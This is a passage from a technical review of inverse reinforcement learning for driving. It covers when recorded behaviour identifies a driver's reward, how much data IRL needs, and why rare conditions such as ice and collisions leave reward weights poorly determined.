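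Some ambiguity remains, and Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the driver takes action a in state s, and T(s′|s,a) the probability that s′ follows. For any function v that assigns a long-run value to each state, exactly one reward produces both this behaviour and these values:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The recordings determine the first term, but v can take any value in each state. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The driver's behaviour provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one unknown per state. A model with 1,000 states and five actions has 5,000 reward values, and even perfect knowledge of the driver's behaviour would leave 1,000 unknowns.

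Cao and colleagues demonstrated this on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They gave the fitting procedure the exact policy, so sampling error could not affect the result. They ran the procedure from six initial guesses, and it reproduced the policy almost perfectly but did not recover the true reward.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for continuous states, such as a car's position and speed. For a fixed starting distribution and fixed dynamics, behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and up to changes in situations the driver has no chance of reaching.

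### Watching the same reward under different dynamics

Behaviour in a second environment can remove most of this freedom. Suppose two drivers share a reward but face different dynamics or discount the future differently. Each driver's behaviour gives a formula for the reward, with its own unknown v. The two formulas must agree, so subtracting one from the other gives nk equations in only 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that if the environments differ enough, the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects behaviour. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition intuitively, showing that identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same altered reward.

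In the ten-state problem, the first policy came from someone with a discount factor of 0.95. Adding the policy of someone with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25 was enough to recover the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the condition into one that a computer can check. They stack the transition probabilities of both environments into a single matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of that matrix (the number of independent equations) is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. In 100 random problems with 18 states each, the rank was always the required 35. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in slipperiness, with a move going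 astray with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other.

These theorems depend on strong assumptions. The researcher must know the dynamics, the discount factors and λ. The drivers must understand the dynamics they face, and a driver who misjudges ice does not. The two drivers must also share one reward, so the result fails if people care more about comfort when it rains. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

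Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, including the driver's actions, the full reward cannot be identified, however many drivers or environments are observed. Weather is one such variable. A driver may hate rain but cannot stop it by driving differently, so the dislike does not affect how they drive and cannot be inferred from driving data. This suggests that engineers do not need to identify the full reward.

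A reward is good enough for a new environment if every reward that fits the existing data leads to the best behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens exactly when watching a driver in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the traveller about. Data from experts under four wind patterns was not enough to identify the reward, but the one they recovered still produced the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

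### What one motorway leaves open

The recordings that Huang and colleagues used all come from one short stretch of highway on one morning. Traffic varied from scene to scene, but the road surface could hardly have changed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in v²/16 metres, where v is its speed in m/s. One driver might keep the gap above the actual braking distance for the road conditions, while another keeps it above v²/16 out of habit. They drive identically on this road, but on a wet road only the first leaves more room.

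Recordings from wet roads or steep descents could distinguish these drivers, but more hours on the same motorway would not, nor would recordings from a hundred other motorways with the same grip. The theorem about discount factors is little help here. Patient and impatient people do share a motorway, but the recordings don't measure anyone's discount factor, and a driver in a hurry may instead place more weight on speed.

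### When a linear reward settles the matter

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the maximum entropy formula gives

log [P(ζ₁) / P(ζ₂)] = w · [f(ζ₁) − f(ζ₂)]

for any two trajectories from the same scene. Only differences between features affect behaviour. If two features always change together, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that what is identifiable in an environment depends on the range of feature differences that its possible trajectories can produce.

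The queue example has three features: covering the stretch at speed, crashing, and passing the 30-metre mark without braking. On the dry road, the three choices have feature values (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1). Crashing and passing the mark without braking always occur together there, so weights of −10 and 0 on these two features fit the data as well as 0 and −10, or −5 and −5. On the wet road, braking at 30 metres has the values (1, 1, 0), which separates the two features.

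A researcher could instead drop the feature for the 30-metre mark. Dry-road data would then determine the weight on crashing, but only because the researcher had ruled out the competing explanation by assumption. The recordings would be no more informative than before.

Assuming a form for the reward can make it identifiable. Rolland and colleagues studied a standard 400-state economic model of a firm's investment decisions. Observing firms in two environments did not identify an unrestricted reward, because the relevant matrix had rank 552 and identification required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, the rank reached the required 803 and the reward was exactly identifiable.

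For driving, the assumption is legitimate if there are reasons outside the recordings to believe that the listed features are what drivers respond to, and if the features keep their meaning on the new road. Collision does, provided that someone recalculates it with the new dynamics. A fixed braking mark does not, and a time headway of two seconds is doubtful, because it leaves much less margin on ice. A close fit to dry-road data cannot justify the choice, since the crash reward and the braking-point reward fit equally well. (Some neural-network methods use a different restriction, that the reward depends on the state alone.)

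Economists face the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, which studies people's preferences through their sequences of decisions. They commonly assume that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state, often setting it to zero. This supplies the missing number for each state. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor still gives a perfect fit but can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the queue example, suppose a researcher sets the reward to zero for braking and for the states after a stop or a crash, where the driver has no choice left. The result is the braking-point reward.

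### Averaging the rewards that remain

Sometimes researchers have neither a second environment to observe nor a trustworthy list of features. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, distinguish three ways to proceed. A researcher can arbitrarily pick any reward compatible with the observed behaviour, choose the policy that loses least under the least favourable compatible reward, or choose the policy that does best on average across the compatible rewards. They favour the average because they consider the worst-case approach too cautious and generally hard to compute.

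A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy that does best on average across the compatible rewards is the best policy for their average, or *centroid*. The compatible set is unbounded, so Lazzati and Metelli have to bound it before averaging. They prove that restricting every reward value to between −1 and 1 can favour some policies over others. Instead, they limit the values of states and the differences in value between actions, which gives every policy they consider the same weight in the original environment.

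For an entropy-regularised driver, the centroid is then log π(a|s) after rescaling, where π(a|s) is the probability that the driver takes action a in state s. For a driver who always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid is 1 for that action and 0 for the others in every state the driver visits.

The centroid, log π(a|s), is easy to calculate, but Rawat and Rust give the same reward as an example of a trivial estimate, which fits behaviour perfectly without being the true reward. In the queue example, the centroid is −1.31 for braking at 60 metres and −0.31 for carrying on. At 30 metres, it is almost 0 for braking and −10 for carrying on. A planner that uses these numbers on the wet road will carry on at 60 metres, brake at 30 metres and crash. Lazzati and Metelli's method accepts constraints in the new environment, and a ban on collisions would make the planner brake at 60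 metres, but this safe behaviour would come from the ban and not from the recordings.

Their guarantees concern how well data recover the centroid. For a driver who always acts the same way in each state, the number of trajectories needed for exact recovery grows in inverse proportion to the chance that a trajectory includes the rarest state the driver visits. If the driver visits 100 states and a trajectory has a 1 per cent chance of including the rarest, about 760 trajectories are enough with 95 per cent confidence. In the original environment, planning with the exact centroid gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward. In other environments, the centroid may be far from the true reward, however accurately it is estimated.

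Lazzati and Metelli simulated small grids in which the new environment reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the traveller right. As the formula implies, the resulting policies mostly repeated the expert's actions wherever they could. Averaging is therefore a sensible default only where the old actions still have acceptable consequences.

### Choosing where to watch the driver

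In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) reduce the ambiguity by choosing the environments where the expert gives demonstrations. They assume a linear reward with known features, an expert with a known degree of inconsistency, and a fixed list of available dynamics. Their method first cycles through the list to estimate the weights roughly. For each environment, it then calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to small changes in the weights. It then chooses the environment where the next demonstration should reveal most about the combinations of weights that are still uncertain.

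In the queue example, data from another dry road would not help show how to divide the 10-point deduction, but data from a wet road would. If the driver approached the queue ten times in the wet and braked at 60 metres each time, the evidence would favour the crash reward over the braking-point reward by about 500,000 to 1. The same data would hardly distinguish a crash penalty of 10 from one of 15, because either penalty makes crashes very rare.

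Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial cycle, the loss in the worst of the listed environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are listed. In an environment outside the list, a further error can remain because parts of the reward that matter there are not revealed in any listed environment. More demonstrations in the listed environments cannot remove this error.

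They tested the method on randomly generated problems with 20 states, five actions and ten available environments. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 environments not used in training. In one type of training set, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other some were much more alike than others. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100, averaged over 20 runs.

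| Method | Evenly diverse training set | Unevenly diverse training set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after an initial cycle | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

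Most of the benefit in the evenly diverse sets came from simply using several environments. Choosing among them mattered more when some were nearly redundant. The initial cycle, which the proof requires, slightly worsened the results.

The last two rows show that a reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred to new conditions worse than copied actions did, contrary to the usual argument for IRL. The test problems were artificial and did not involve roads, but they show that IRL's advantage can disappear when the data leave the reward ambiguous.

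In a second test, the expert had to reach one of three goals in a maze, and the method could choose among 100 layouts. When the method actively chose mazes from the start, 20 demonstrations worked as well as 100 collected by cycling through the mazes. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable cells were equally rewarding.

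Villin and colleagues mention driving simulators as a natural setting for the method, because road conditions are easy to change in a simulator, while a skilled human's time is expensive. They have not tested the method there, and their experiments cover only small problems with a finite set of states. The method needs someone who can change the conditions and ask a person to drive again, which is impossible with an archive of motorway recordings.

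## How much driving data does it take?

How much data IRL needs depends on the version. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* says that IRL demands a lot of data but gives no figure. Its warning covers the whole family, from weighted sums of features to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one neural network learns to tell human driving from simulated driving while a second learns to drive. Huang and colleagues associate the need for a "wealth of data" with a different group of methods, neural networks that predict motion without strong assumptions about the driver. They fitted their own linear reward to about a minute of driving.

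### The first bound

Abbeel and Ng proved that their feature-matching method works with high probability if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ).

Here k is the number of features, each scaled between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The learned policy may earn up to ε less total reward than the human, and δ is the accepted probability that this guarantee fails. The reward at any moment is at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). ε(1 − γ) is therefore the permitted loss as a share of that maximum.

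For eight features, a permitted loss of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives 16/0.01 × ln 320, or about 9,200 demonstrations. Lowering the permitted loss to 1 per cent raises this to about 920,000. With sixteen features and a permitted loss of 10 per cent, the formula gives about 20,700.

These numbers are pessimistic. The proof bounds how far each feature's average over m demonstrations can stray from its true average, assuming only that features lie between 0 and 1. If people drive similarly, the averages converge with far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region, where each move went astray 30 per cent of the time. For a 10 per cent loss, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, but the method came close to the expert's performance after only a few.

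The same experiment compared IRL with copying while varying only the number of demonstrations. A learner that repeated the expert's action in every cell it had seen, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than IRL. IRL needed even fewer when the researchers specified in advance which regions carried any reward. The grid suited IRL because the true reward was a weighted sum of the listed features, but the result still suggests that inferring a reward can take less data than copying actions.

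### A faster rate, and what it leaves uncertain

In earlier theory for linear rewards, the loss from limited data shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the loss tenfold took a hundred times as much data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a rate of 1/n for maximum entropy models, so ten times as much data is enough. It also proves that no estimator can beat this rate when the model is correct and actions have fixed outcomes, even if the researcher already knows the approximate reward weights.

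In that case, when n is large, the fitted model's average log-probability for new driving is about d/(2n) lower than the true model's, where d is the number of weights. Huang and colleagues learned seven weights from 35 clips per driver, which gives 7/70, or 0.1. The fitted model would then give a typical trajectory a probability about 10 per cent lower than the true model would. With 350 independent clips, the difference would be about 1 per cent.

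The guarantee requires that the data can determine every weight and that n exceeds a threshold, which is higher when some combination of weights barely affects behaviour. The theorem still applies if the assumed reward has the wrong form, but the estimate then approaches only the best weights that form allows.

Predicting well also takes much less data than estimating the weights precisely. In the lane change with three candidates and weights of 2 on speed and −2 on risk, the model's probabilities give speed a variance of 0.034 across the candidates, risk a variance of 0.059, and the two a covariance of 0.031. Under standard likelihood theory, inverting this two-by-two matrix and dividing by n gives the variances of the estimated weights, which are about 56/n for speed and 33/n for risk.

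After 100 independent observations of the scene, the shortfall in log-probability is only 2/200, or 0.01. The standard errors are still 0.75 on speed and 0.57 on risk, which is large for weights of size 2. Reducing the standard error on speed to 0.2 takes about 1,400 observations. Faster candidates also tend to be riskier in this scene, so a risk weight that is too negative can offset a speed weight that is too large. A hundred demonstrations may therefore be enough to predict the same manoeuvre but far too few for a road where speed and risk vary separately.

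A reward that isn't linear can require much more data. If it may take a separate value for every state and action, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of those values, even when a simulator lets the researcher sample any state. Assuming that the reward is smooth reduces the data needed, but by less than assuming it is linear. In standard curve-fitting theory, the squared error for a function of eight variables (the number needed to describe a car and two neighbours) with two derivatives falls as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of samples. Halving that error takes eight times the data, compared with twice the data for a fixed list of weights. A neural network can do better if the true function has a simpler structure, but nobody can count on that in advance.

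IRL also doesn't generally need more data than behavioural cloning. *Fast Rates* points out that cloning achieves the same 1/n rate when a policy with d features describes the human well. IRL is therefore the better choice when the driver's reward is simple but the resulting behaviour is complicated, and cloning is better in the opposite case.

### Demonstrations, dynamics and computation

Abbeel and Ng's bound covers only the number of demonstrations IRL needs. It assumes that the researcher already knows the dynamics and has a program that finds the best policy for any reward, so it leaves out the data needed to learn how a car responds to its controls or how other drivers respond to the car. Huang and colleagues used ready-made models of the car and the surrounding traffic, which saved data but risked introducing errors that more demonstrations would not remove.

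*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) first estimates the human's policy and then reconstructs one particular reward from it. Its bound on the total error has separate terms for the policy estimate, the approximation of the dynamics, and the iterative calculation that produces the reward. More recordings of people shrink the first term, but an approximation error remains in the second.

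Some methods also need practice in the environment. In adversarial imitation learning, the computer learns a reward that separates human from machine behaviour, improves its policy under that reward, tries the policy out, and repeats. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists how many human demonstrations and practice episodes such methods need in theory. For flexible models and inconsistent experts, two earlier methods need both numbers to grow as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many of each. The paper's new algorithm needs both to grow only as 1/ε, but its ε measures error on a modified objective that includes penalties on the reward and the policy, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

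The same table lists cloning with no practice episodes. An adversarial method that uses a million episodes may have used very few human demonstrations, so saying it needs a lot of data confuses simulated driving with recorded driving. The distinction matters for cars because practice on real roads is dangerous, and the value of practice in simulation depends on how well the simulator represents other drivers.

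Learning a reward also takes computing time. Huang and colleagues' program took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor to learn one driver's reward from 35 clips, and it spent most of that time simulating the candidate trajectories. Larger problems can take far longer.

### From one minute to hundreds of hours

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network with about 88,700 parameters to score candidate trajectories. They had 182,032 recorded 11-second scenes from Las Vegas, or about 556 hours of driving, and used three fifths of them, about 334 hours, for training. That is roughly 17,000 times the minute or so of motorway driving that Huang and colleagues had for each driver, but the network also has almost 13,000 times as many parameters as their model, which had seven learned weights.

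The largest study models route choice, not vehicle control. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned a reward from 110 million trips on a worldwide network with about 200 million states. Each state is a road segment and each action is a turn, so the reward contains nothing about braking or the gap to the car ahead. In their global test, the recommended route exactly matched the driver's on 49.6 per cent of trips, up from 42.8 per cent when routes were chosen by travel time plus hand-tuned penalties.

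The researchers also compared reward forms on the same data from nine cities. The table shows results for their own algorithm and parameter counts for the corresponding worldwide models.

| Reward | Parameters | Exact matches, car trips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| One weight for every connection in the road graph | 360 million | 49.3% |
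| Neural network plus one weight for every connection | about 360 million | 50.3% |

Hand-tuned penalties scored 42.7 per cent in these cities. The weighted sum achieved over a third of the total gain with about a hundred-thousandth of the parameters. The neural network added less than one percentage point. Separate weights for individual connections added much more. These weights partly correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a usable road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned a large bonus for that stretch. Such a weight is useful there but gives no information about roads without recorded trips.

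Barnes and colleagues had 110 million trips available, and their obstacle was computation. Most IRL algorithms have to solve a planning problem at every update, and here each destination changes the problem. They divided the world into regions and trained a reward for each, but training still took 1.4 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines. Compressing the road graph made training 2.7 times as fast and hardly affected the routes.

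The next table sets these studies beside others whose results appear above. The last two rows are about route choice.

| Study | Form of reward | Fitted parameters | Training data | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abbeel and Ng | Weighted sum | 15 | 2 minutes of simulated driving per style | Same simulator |
| Huang and colleagues | Weighted sum | 7 | 35 clips from at most 70 seconds of one driver | Other clips from the same passage |
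| Wu and colleagues | Weighted sum | 4 or 6 | 80 single cars or 150 interacting pairs | Other cars, on familiar and new roads |
| Samavi and colleagues | Weighted sum | 7 | 917 lane changes | 163 other lane changes |
| Phan-Minh and colleagues | Neural network | About 88,700 | About 334 hours of city driving | Other recorded scenes, then the Las Vegas Strip |
| Ziebart and colleagues | Weighted sum | 22 | Part of 100,000 miles by 25 taxi drivers | Other trips |
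| Barnes and colleagues | Neural network plus a weight for every connection | About 360 million | 110 million trips | Trips on other dates |

Dividing the driving time by the number of parameters gives about 8 seconds per parameter for Abbeel and Ng, at most 10 for Huang and colleagues, and 14 for Phan-Minh and colleagues. No theory predicts that these ratios should be similar, and a network's parameters are not separate preferences in the way that seven weights are. Still, the similarity is consistent with the view that the neural network, not IRL itself, requires the hundreds of hours of driving.

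The table shows how much data researchers used, which may be far more or far less than they needed. The road, reward and test also differ between rows. Measuring how much data is needed requires keeping the method and test fixed while increasing the size of the training set. Abbeel and Ng did this for IRL on a grid, and Villin and colleagues did it for IRL on random problems and mazes, but none of these experiments involved a road. Zhou and colleagues' rates are theorems about imitation in general, so they can't tell us how many hours of driving are needed either.

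### Why hours are a poor measure

The bounds are stated in numbers of independent demonstrations, but each moment in a driving recording closely resembles the one before. Belomestny and colleagues therefore model driving recordings as a chain of dependent observations.

Suppose neighbouring samples of a feature such as headway have a correlation of ρ, and the correlation fades by the same factor with every further step. By a standard formula, n samples then estimate the average about as well as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. Recording ten times a second gives 36,000 samples an hour. If ρ is 0.98, these are equivalent to about 360 independent samples, or one every ten seconds. Recording twenty times a second would double the file size but leave the number of equivalent independent samples almost unchanged.

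Cutting the recording into overlapping clips doesn't help either. A 70-second passage yields only 14 non-overlapping five-second clips. If Huang and colleagues' 35 training clips count as at most 14 independent ones, the expected shortfall in log-probability is at least 0.25 instead of 0.1, although the formula is only a rough guide for so few clips.

Clips from the same driver reflect that driver's habits. This is fine for learning that driver's reward, but it limits what the clips reveal about drivers in general. Huang and colleagues, for example, learned a shared reward from 150 clips of 20 vehicles. Suppose, for illustration, that two clips from one driver have a correlation of 0.2 in some feature and clips from different drivers have none. Survey statisticians would divide 150 by 1 + 6.5 × 0.2, where 6.5 is the average number of other clips from the same driver, and get about 65 independent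 clips. Even unlimited recordings of those 20 people would be equivalent to no more than 100 independent clips, so recording new drivers adds more information than recording the same drivers for longer.

A reward learned in one region can be less accurate in another, as Barnes and colleagues found. Many more trips from one city are therefore a poor substitute for trips from the city where people will use the routes.

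Averaging may not solve the problem caused by measurement noise. Huang and colleagues used motorway recordings noisy enough that they first smoothed every trajectory over two-second windows. Without smoothing, one would estimate acceleration from three successive positions a tenth of a second apart. If each position has an independent error of one centimetre, the acceleration has an error of about 2.4 m/s², not far below the 3 m/s² that their traffic model treats as comfortable braking.

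Errors in speed roughly cancel over many samples. But the comfort features use the size of the acceleration regardless of its sign, so noise makes driving look rougher on average. Another thousand hours of data from the same cameras would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias. Smoothing the data reduces the bias but can also flatten a brief, hard press on the brake, which a researcher may want to learn from.

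The type of driving in the data matters as well as the number of hours. Of Phan-Minh and colleagues' scenes, 89.6 per cent are tagged "straight" and 29.4 per cent "stopped" (a scene can have both tags). The researchers wanted the car to learn to follow traffic, so they removed every scene in which the human driver changed lane. Their 334 hours are a large training set for learning to follow a car along the Strip, but they contain no demonstrations of when a driver would pull out to overtake.

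## Why do rare and unusual road conditions cause trouble?

A car that suddenly crosses the centre line, a sheet of ice and an unfamiliar roundabout each differ from ordinary driving data for a different reason. When a car crosses the line, the road surface and the driver's own car still behave as usual, but such events are rare, so recordings contain very few examples of how people respond.

Ice, fog and roadworks may last for days and affect thousands of drivers. They change tyre grip, visibility or which part of the road drivers may use, so a model fitted to normal conditions may have the wrong features or dynamics. An unfamiliar layout, such as a roundabout, is unusual only relative to the training data. Local drivers use it every day, and a researcher can record them with a camera.

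### How seldom they appear in driving data

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs from the robotaxi company Waymo for difficult situations. Automatic rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept roughly 30 per cent of that selection, or 0.03 per cent of the total. These situations fall into eleven categories, so any single kind of hazard is rarer still. The categories include roadworks, cars cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road, but also difficult encounters at intersections and with pedestrians and cyclists. None of the categories is for weather. Some of the selected clips come from cars that were driving themselves, so they aren't demonstrations of human driving.

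Other researchers have collected difficult scenes on purpose. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenes, which include bad weather, road closures, roadworks and accidents. The 500 training scenes add up to 75 minutes. Even overtaking, lane changes and night driving count as rare in this dataset.

The share of each event in a collection of unusual driving clips doesn't show how often that event happens on the road. *nuReasoning* (2026) warns of this for its own 20,000 clips. Which clips count as unusual also depends on the screening. Experts accepted about 82 per cent of the clips that nuReasoning's automatic filter proposed, compared with 30 per cent for Waymo.

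Collisions and near misses are scarcer than difficult scenes in general. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes them as extremely sparse in driving logs, and *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds few hazardous interactions in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a driving simulator to model how people react when an oncoming car enters their lane.

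### How many hours one weight needs

In maximum entropy IRL, the gradient for a weight is the human's feature value minus the average that the model expects. The data determine the weight precisely if a small change in it would noticeably shift that average. Differentiating the average with respect to the weight gives

Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)² − [Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)]²,

which is the variance of the feature across the candidate trajectories, weighted by the model's probabilities. The total information about the weight is the sum of these variances over all recorded scenes:

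I = Σᵢ Varᵢ(f), with a standard error of about 1/√I.

(This treats the other weights as known. Having to estimate them too can only increase the standard error.)

Suppose a feature is 1 if the driver swerves onto the verge and 0 otherwise. In nearly all driving, no plausible candidate uses the verge, so the feature is 0 for every candidate, its variance is zero, and the scene adds no information about the feature's weight. When an oncoming car crosses the centre line, the driver may have a real choice between braking and swerving. If the model gives each a probability of one half, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible for a feature between 0 and 1. A standard error of 0.1 requires I = 100, which takes 400 such scenes.

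Suppose that one five-second scene in 100,000 contains this choice. Finding 400 such scenes would take 40 million scenes, or about 55,600 hours, which is more than six years of non-stop driving. Phan-Minh and colleagues had more than 500 hours of recordings, which contain at least 360,000 five-second scenes. At this rate, about four would be informative, and the standard error would be about 1.

The requirement grows if drivers strongly prefer one option, because each scene then has a more predictable outcome.

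| Probability of the less likely option | Variance | Informative scenes needed | Hours of driving at one scene in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 400 | 55,600 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1,110 | 154,000 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 10,100 | 1.4 million |

If all the scenes in Waymo's 0.03 per cent were informative about the weight, 1,850 hours of driving would provide 400 of them. But scenes with debris on the road are little help in learning how drivers treat a car that cuts in. If the eleven categories were equally common and only one was informative, collecting 400 informative scenes would take about 20,000 hours.

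Researchers can search a large archive for informative scenes and fit the reward only to those, leaving out the uneventful ones. Selecting by situation, such as taking every scene in which an oncoming car crosses the line, doesn't bias the weights because the likelihood only compares options within a scene. Selecting by what the driver did is riskier. A collection of near misses contains too many drivers who reacted late or left small gaps, so a reward fitted to it would make people look more tolerant of danger than they are.

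If a training set has no informative scenes, the likelihood is the same for any value of the weight. The usual penalty on large weights then sets the weight to zero, which is also the value for a feature that drivers don't care about.

### A feature that cancels out

More data would not help if the reward has the wrong form. Suppose a researcher adds an "icy road" feature that is 1 on ice and 0 elsewhere, with a weight w_ice. All the candidates in an icy scene share the same road, so the feature is 1 for all of them:

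P(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ) + w_ice) / Σ exp(w · f(ζ′) + w_ice) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Σ exp(w · f(ζ′)).

The factor exp(w_ice) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. The ice feature has zero variance, so even a thousand hours of driving on ice would leave its weight undetermined, though the weight would not affect a planner's choice either. This is a simple case of Rolland and colleagues' result that how much a driver dislikes the weather cannot be determined from driving data.

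Ice can change which candidate is chosen only through a feature whose value differs between candidates, such as ice multiplied by speed. The table uses the earlier lane change example, with weights of 2 on speed and −2 on risk, and adds one of the two features with a weight of −3.

| Candidate | Speed | Probability on a dry road | On ice, with the "icy road" feature | On ice, with ice × speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
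| A: wait for the faster car to pass | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| B: pull out early | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| C: brake, then pull out late | 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The combined feature makes the model more cautious on ice, but its weight can only be learned from icy scenes, because the feature is 0 for every candidate on a dry road. In this example, speed has a variance of about 0.032 across the candidates on ice, so estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 3,200 icy lane changes, even if all the other weights were known.

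The number of weights also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Huang and colleagues learned seven weights per driver. If ice, fog and roadworks could each change all seven, the model would need 21 more, seven learned from recordings of each condition.

### A collision weight with no lower limit

Collisions cause the opposite problem. The feature varies strongly between candidates, but drivers almost always choose the same value. Suppose it is 1 for a candidate that hits something and 0 for the others, and nobody in the recordings crashes. The human's value is then always 0, so the gradient for the collision weight is

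−Σᵢ Pᵢ(collision),

where Pᵢ(collision) is the probability the model gives to the colliding candidates in scene i. This gradient is negative at every finite weight. Lowering the weight from −5 to −10 or from −10 to −100 always makes the recordings a little more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum.

In practice, a penalty such as λw² stops the weight from falling for ever. The fit settles where

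Σᵢ Pᵢ(collision) = 2λ|w|.

In 35 scenes that each have one safe candidate trajectory and one colliding candidate that is otherwise equally good, the fitted collision weight is −3.8 with a regularization strength of λ = 0.1, −5.7 with 0.01 and −7.7 with 0.001, even though the driving is identical. Huang and colleagues tried these three values when they tuned their method, and chose 0.01.

However, they fixed the collision weight at −10 because this gave more accurate results than learning it. They don't explain why, but the missing lower limit is a plausible reason. A learned value would have depended on the penalty and on when the fitting stopped, and a weight too close to zero would have left some probability on candidates that end in a crash.

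The exact weight on collisions hardly matters for predicting ordinary driving. A weight of −10 already makes a collision about 22,000 times less likely than an otherwise equal alternative, so −20 would give almost the same predictions.

Recordings without crashes can't show which collision weight is right, and the choice can matter a great deal to a planner that has to accept some risk. Suppose that on an icy road, pulling out is worth 0.8 points more than waiting but carries a 5 per cent chance of a collision. With a collision weight of −10, the expected penalty is 0.5 points, so the planner pulls out. With a weight of −20, the expected penalty is 1 point, so it waits.

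Recorded crashes would limit how negative the fitted collision weight could become. If drivers faced a million choices between otherwise equal safe and colliding options and crashed once, the best-fitting weight would be about −13.8. But most crashes are presumably mistakes, so this weight would reflect how often drivers fail and would be a poor measure of how much they want to avoid a collision.

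### When a learned reward can cope with ice

The main argument for IRL still applies in rare road conditions. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Objective-aware Traffic Simulation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that weather and road surface change how well a car accelerates and brakes, while the driver still wants to go fast and keep a safe gap. A planner with the right reward and an accurate model of the new dynamics can therefore work out how to drive on ice without any demonstrations of it.

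On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, a car travelling at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/50. If its tyres can provide 8 m/s² on a dry road and 1 m/s² on ice, its maximum speed falls from 20 m/s to about 7 m/s. With a reward that favours speed and heavily penalises leaving the road, a planner given the grip on ice will predict that the car would slide off at higher speeds, and will slow it to just below the limit. A policy cloned from dry-road driving would not have learned to slow down for ice.

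This works because the planner uses the new dynamics to recalculate whether the car will leave the road. Now suppose nobody left the road in the recordings and the researcher included only speed and comfort in the reward, with comfort measured by sideways acceleration. A car that enters the icy bend at 14 m/s would need 3.9 m/s² of sideways acceleration to follow it, but the tyres provide only 1 m/s², so the car runs wide. Because this sideways acceleration is lower than on a dry road, the slide gets a better comfort score than following the bend would on a dry road.

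The plan also has to cover the car's stopping distance. At 20 m/s on the same ice, a car needs 200 metres and 20 seconds to stop. A five-second plan, the length Huang and colleagues use, covers only 100 metres. A stationary queue would therefore enter the plan too late for the car to stop, even if the reward and the dynamics are correct. A longer plan would solve this, and so would a penalty for driving too fast to stop within the visible distance.

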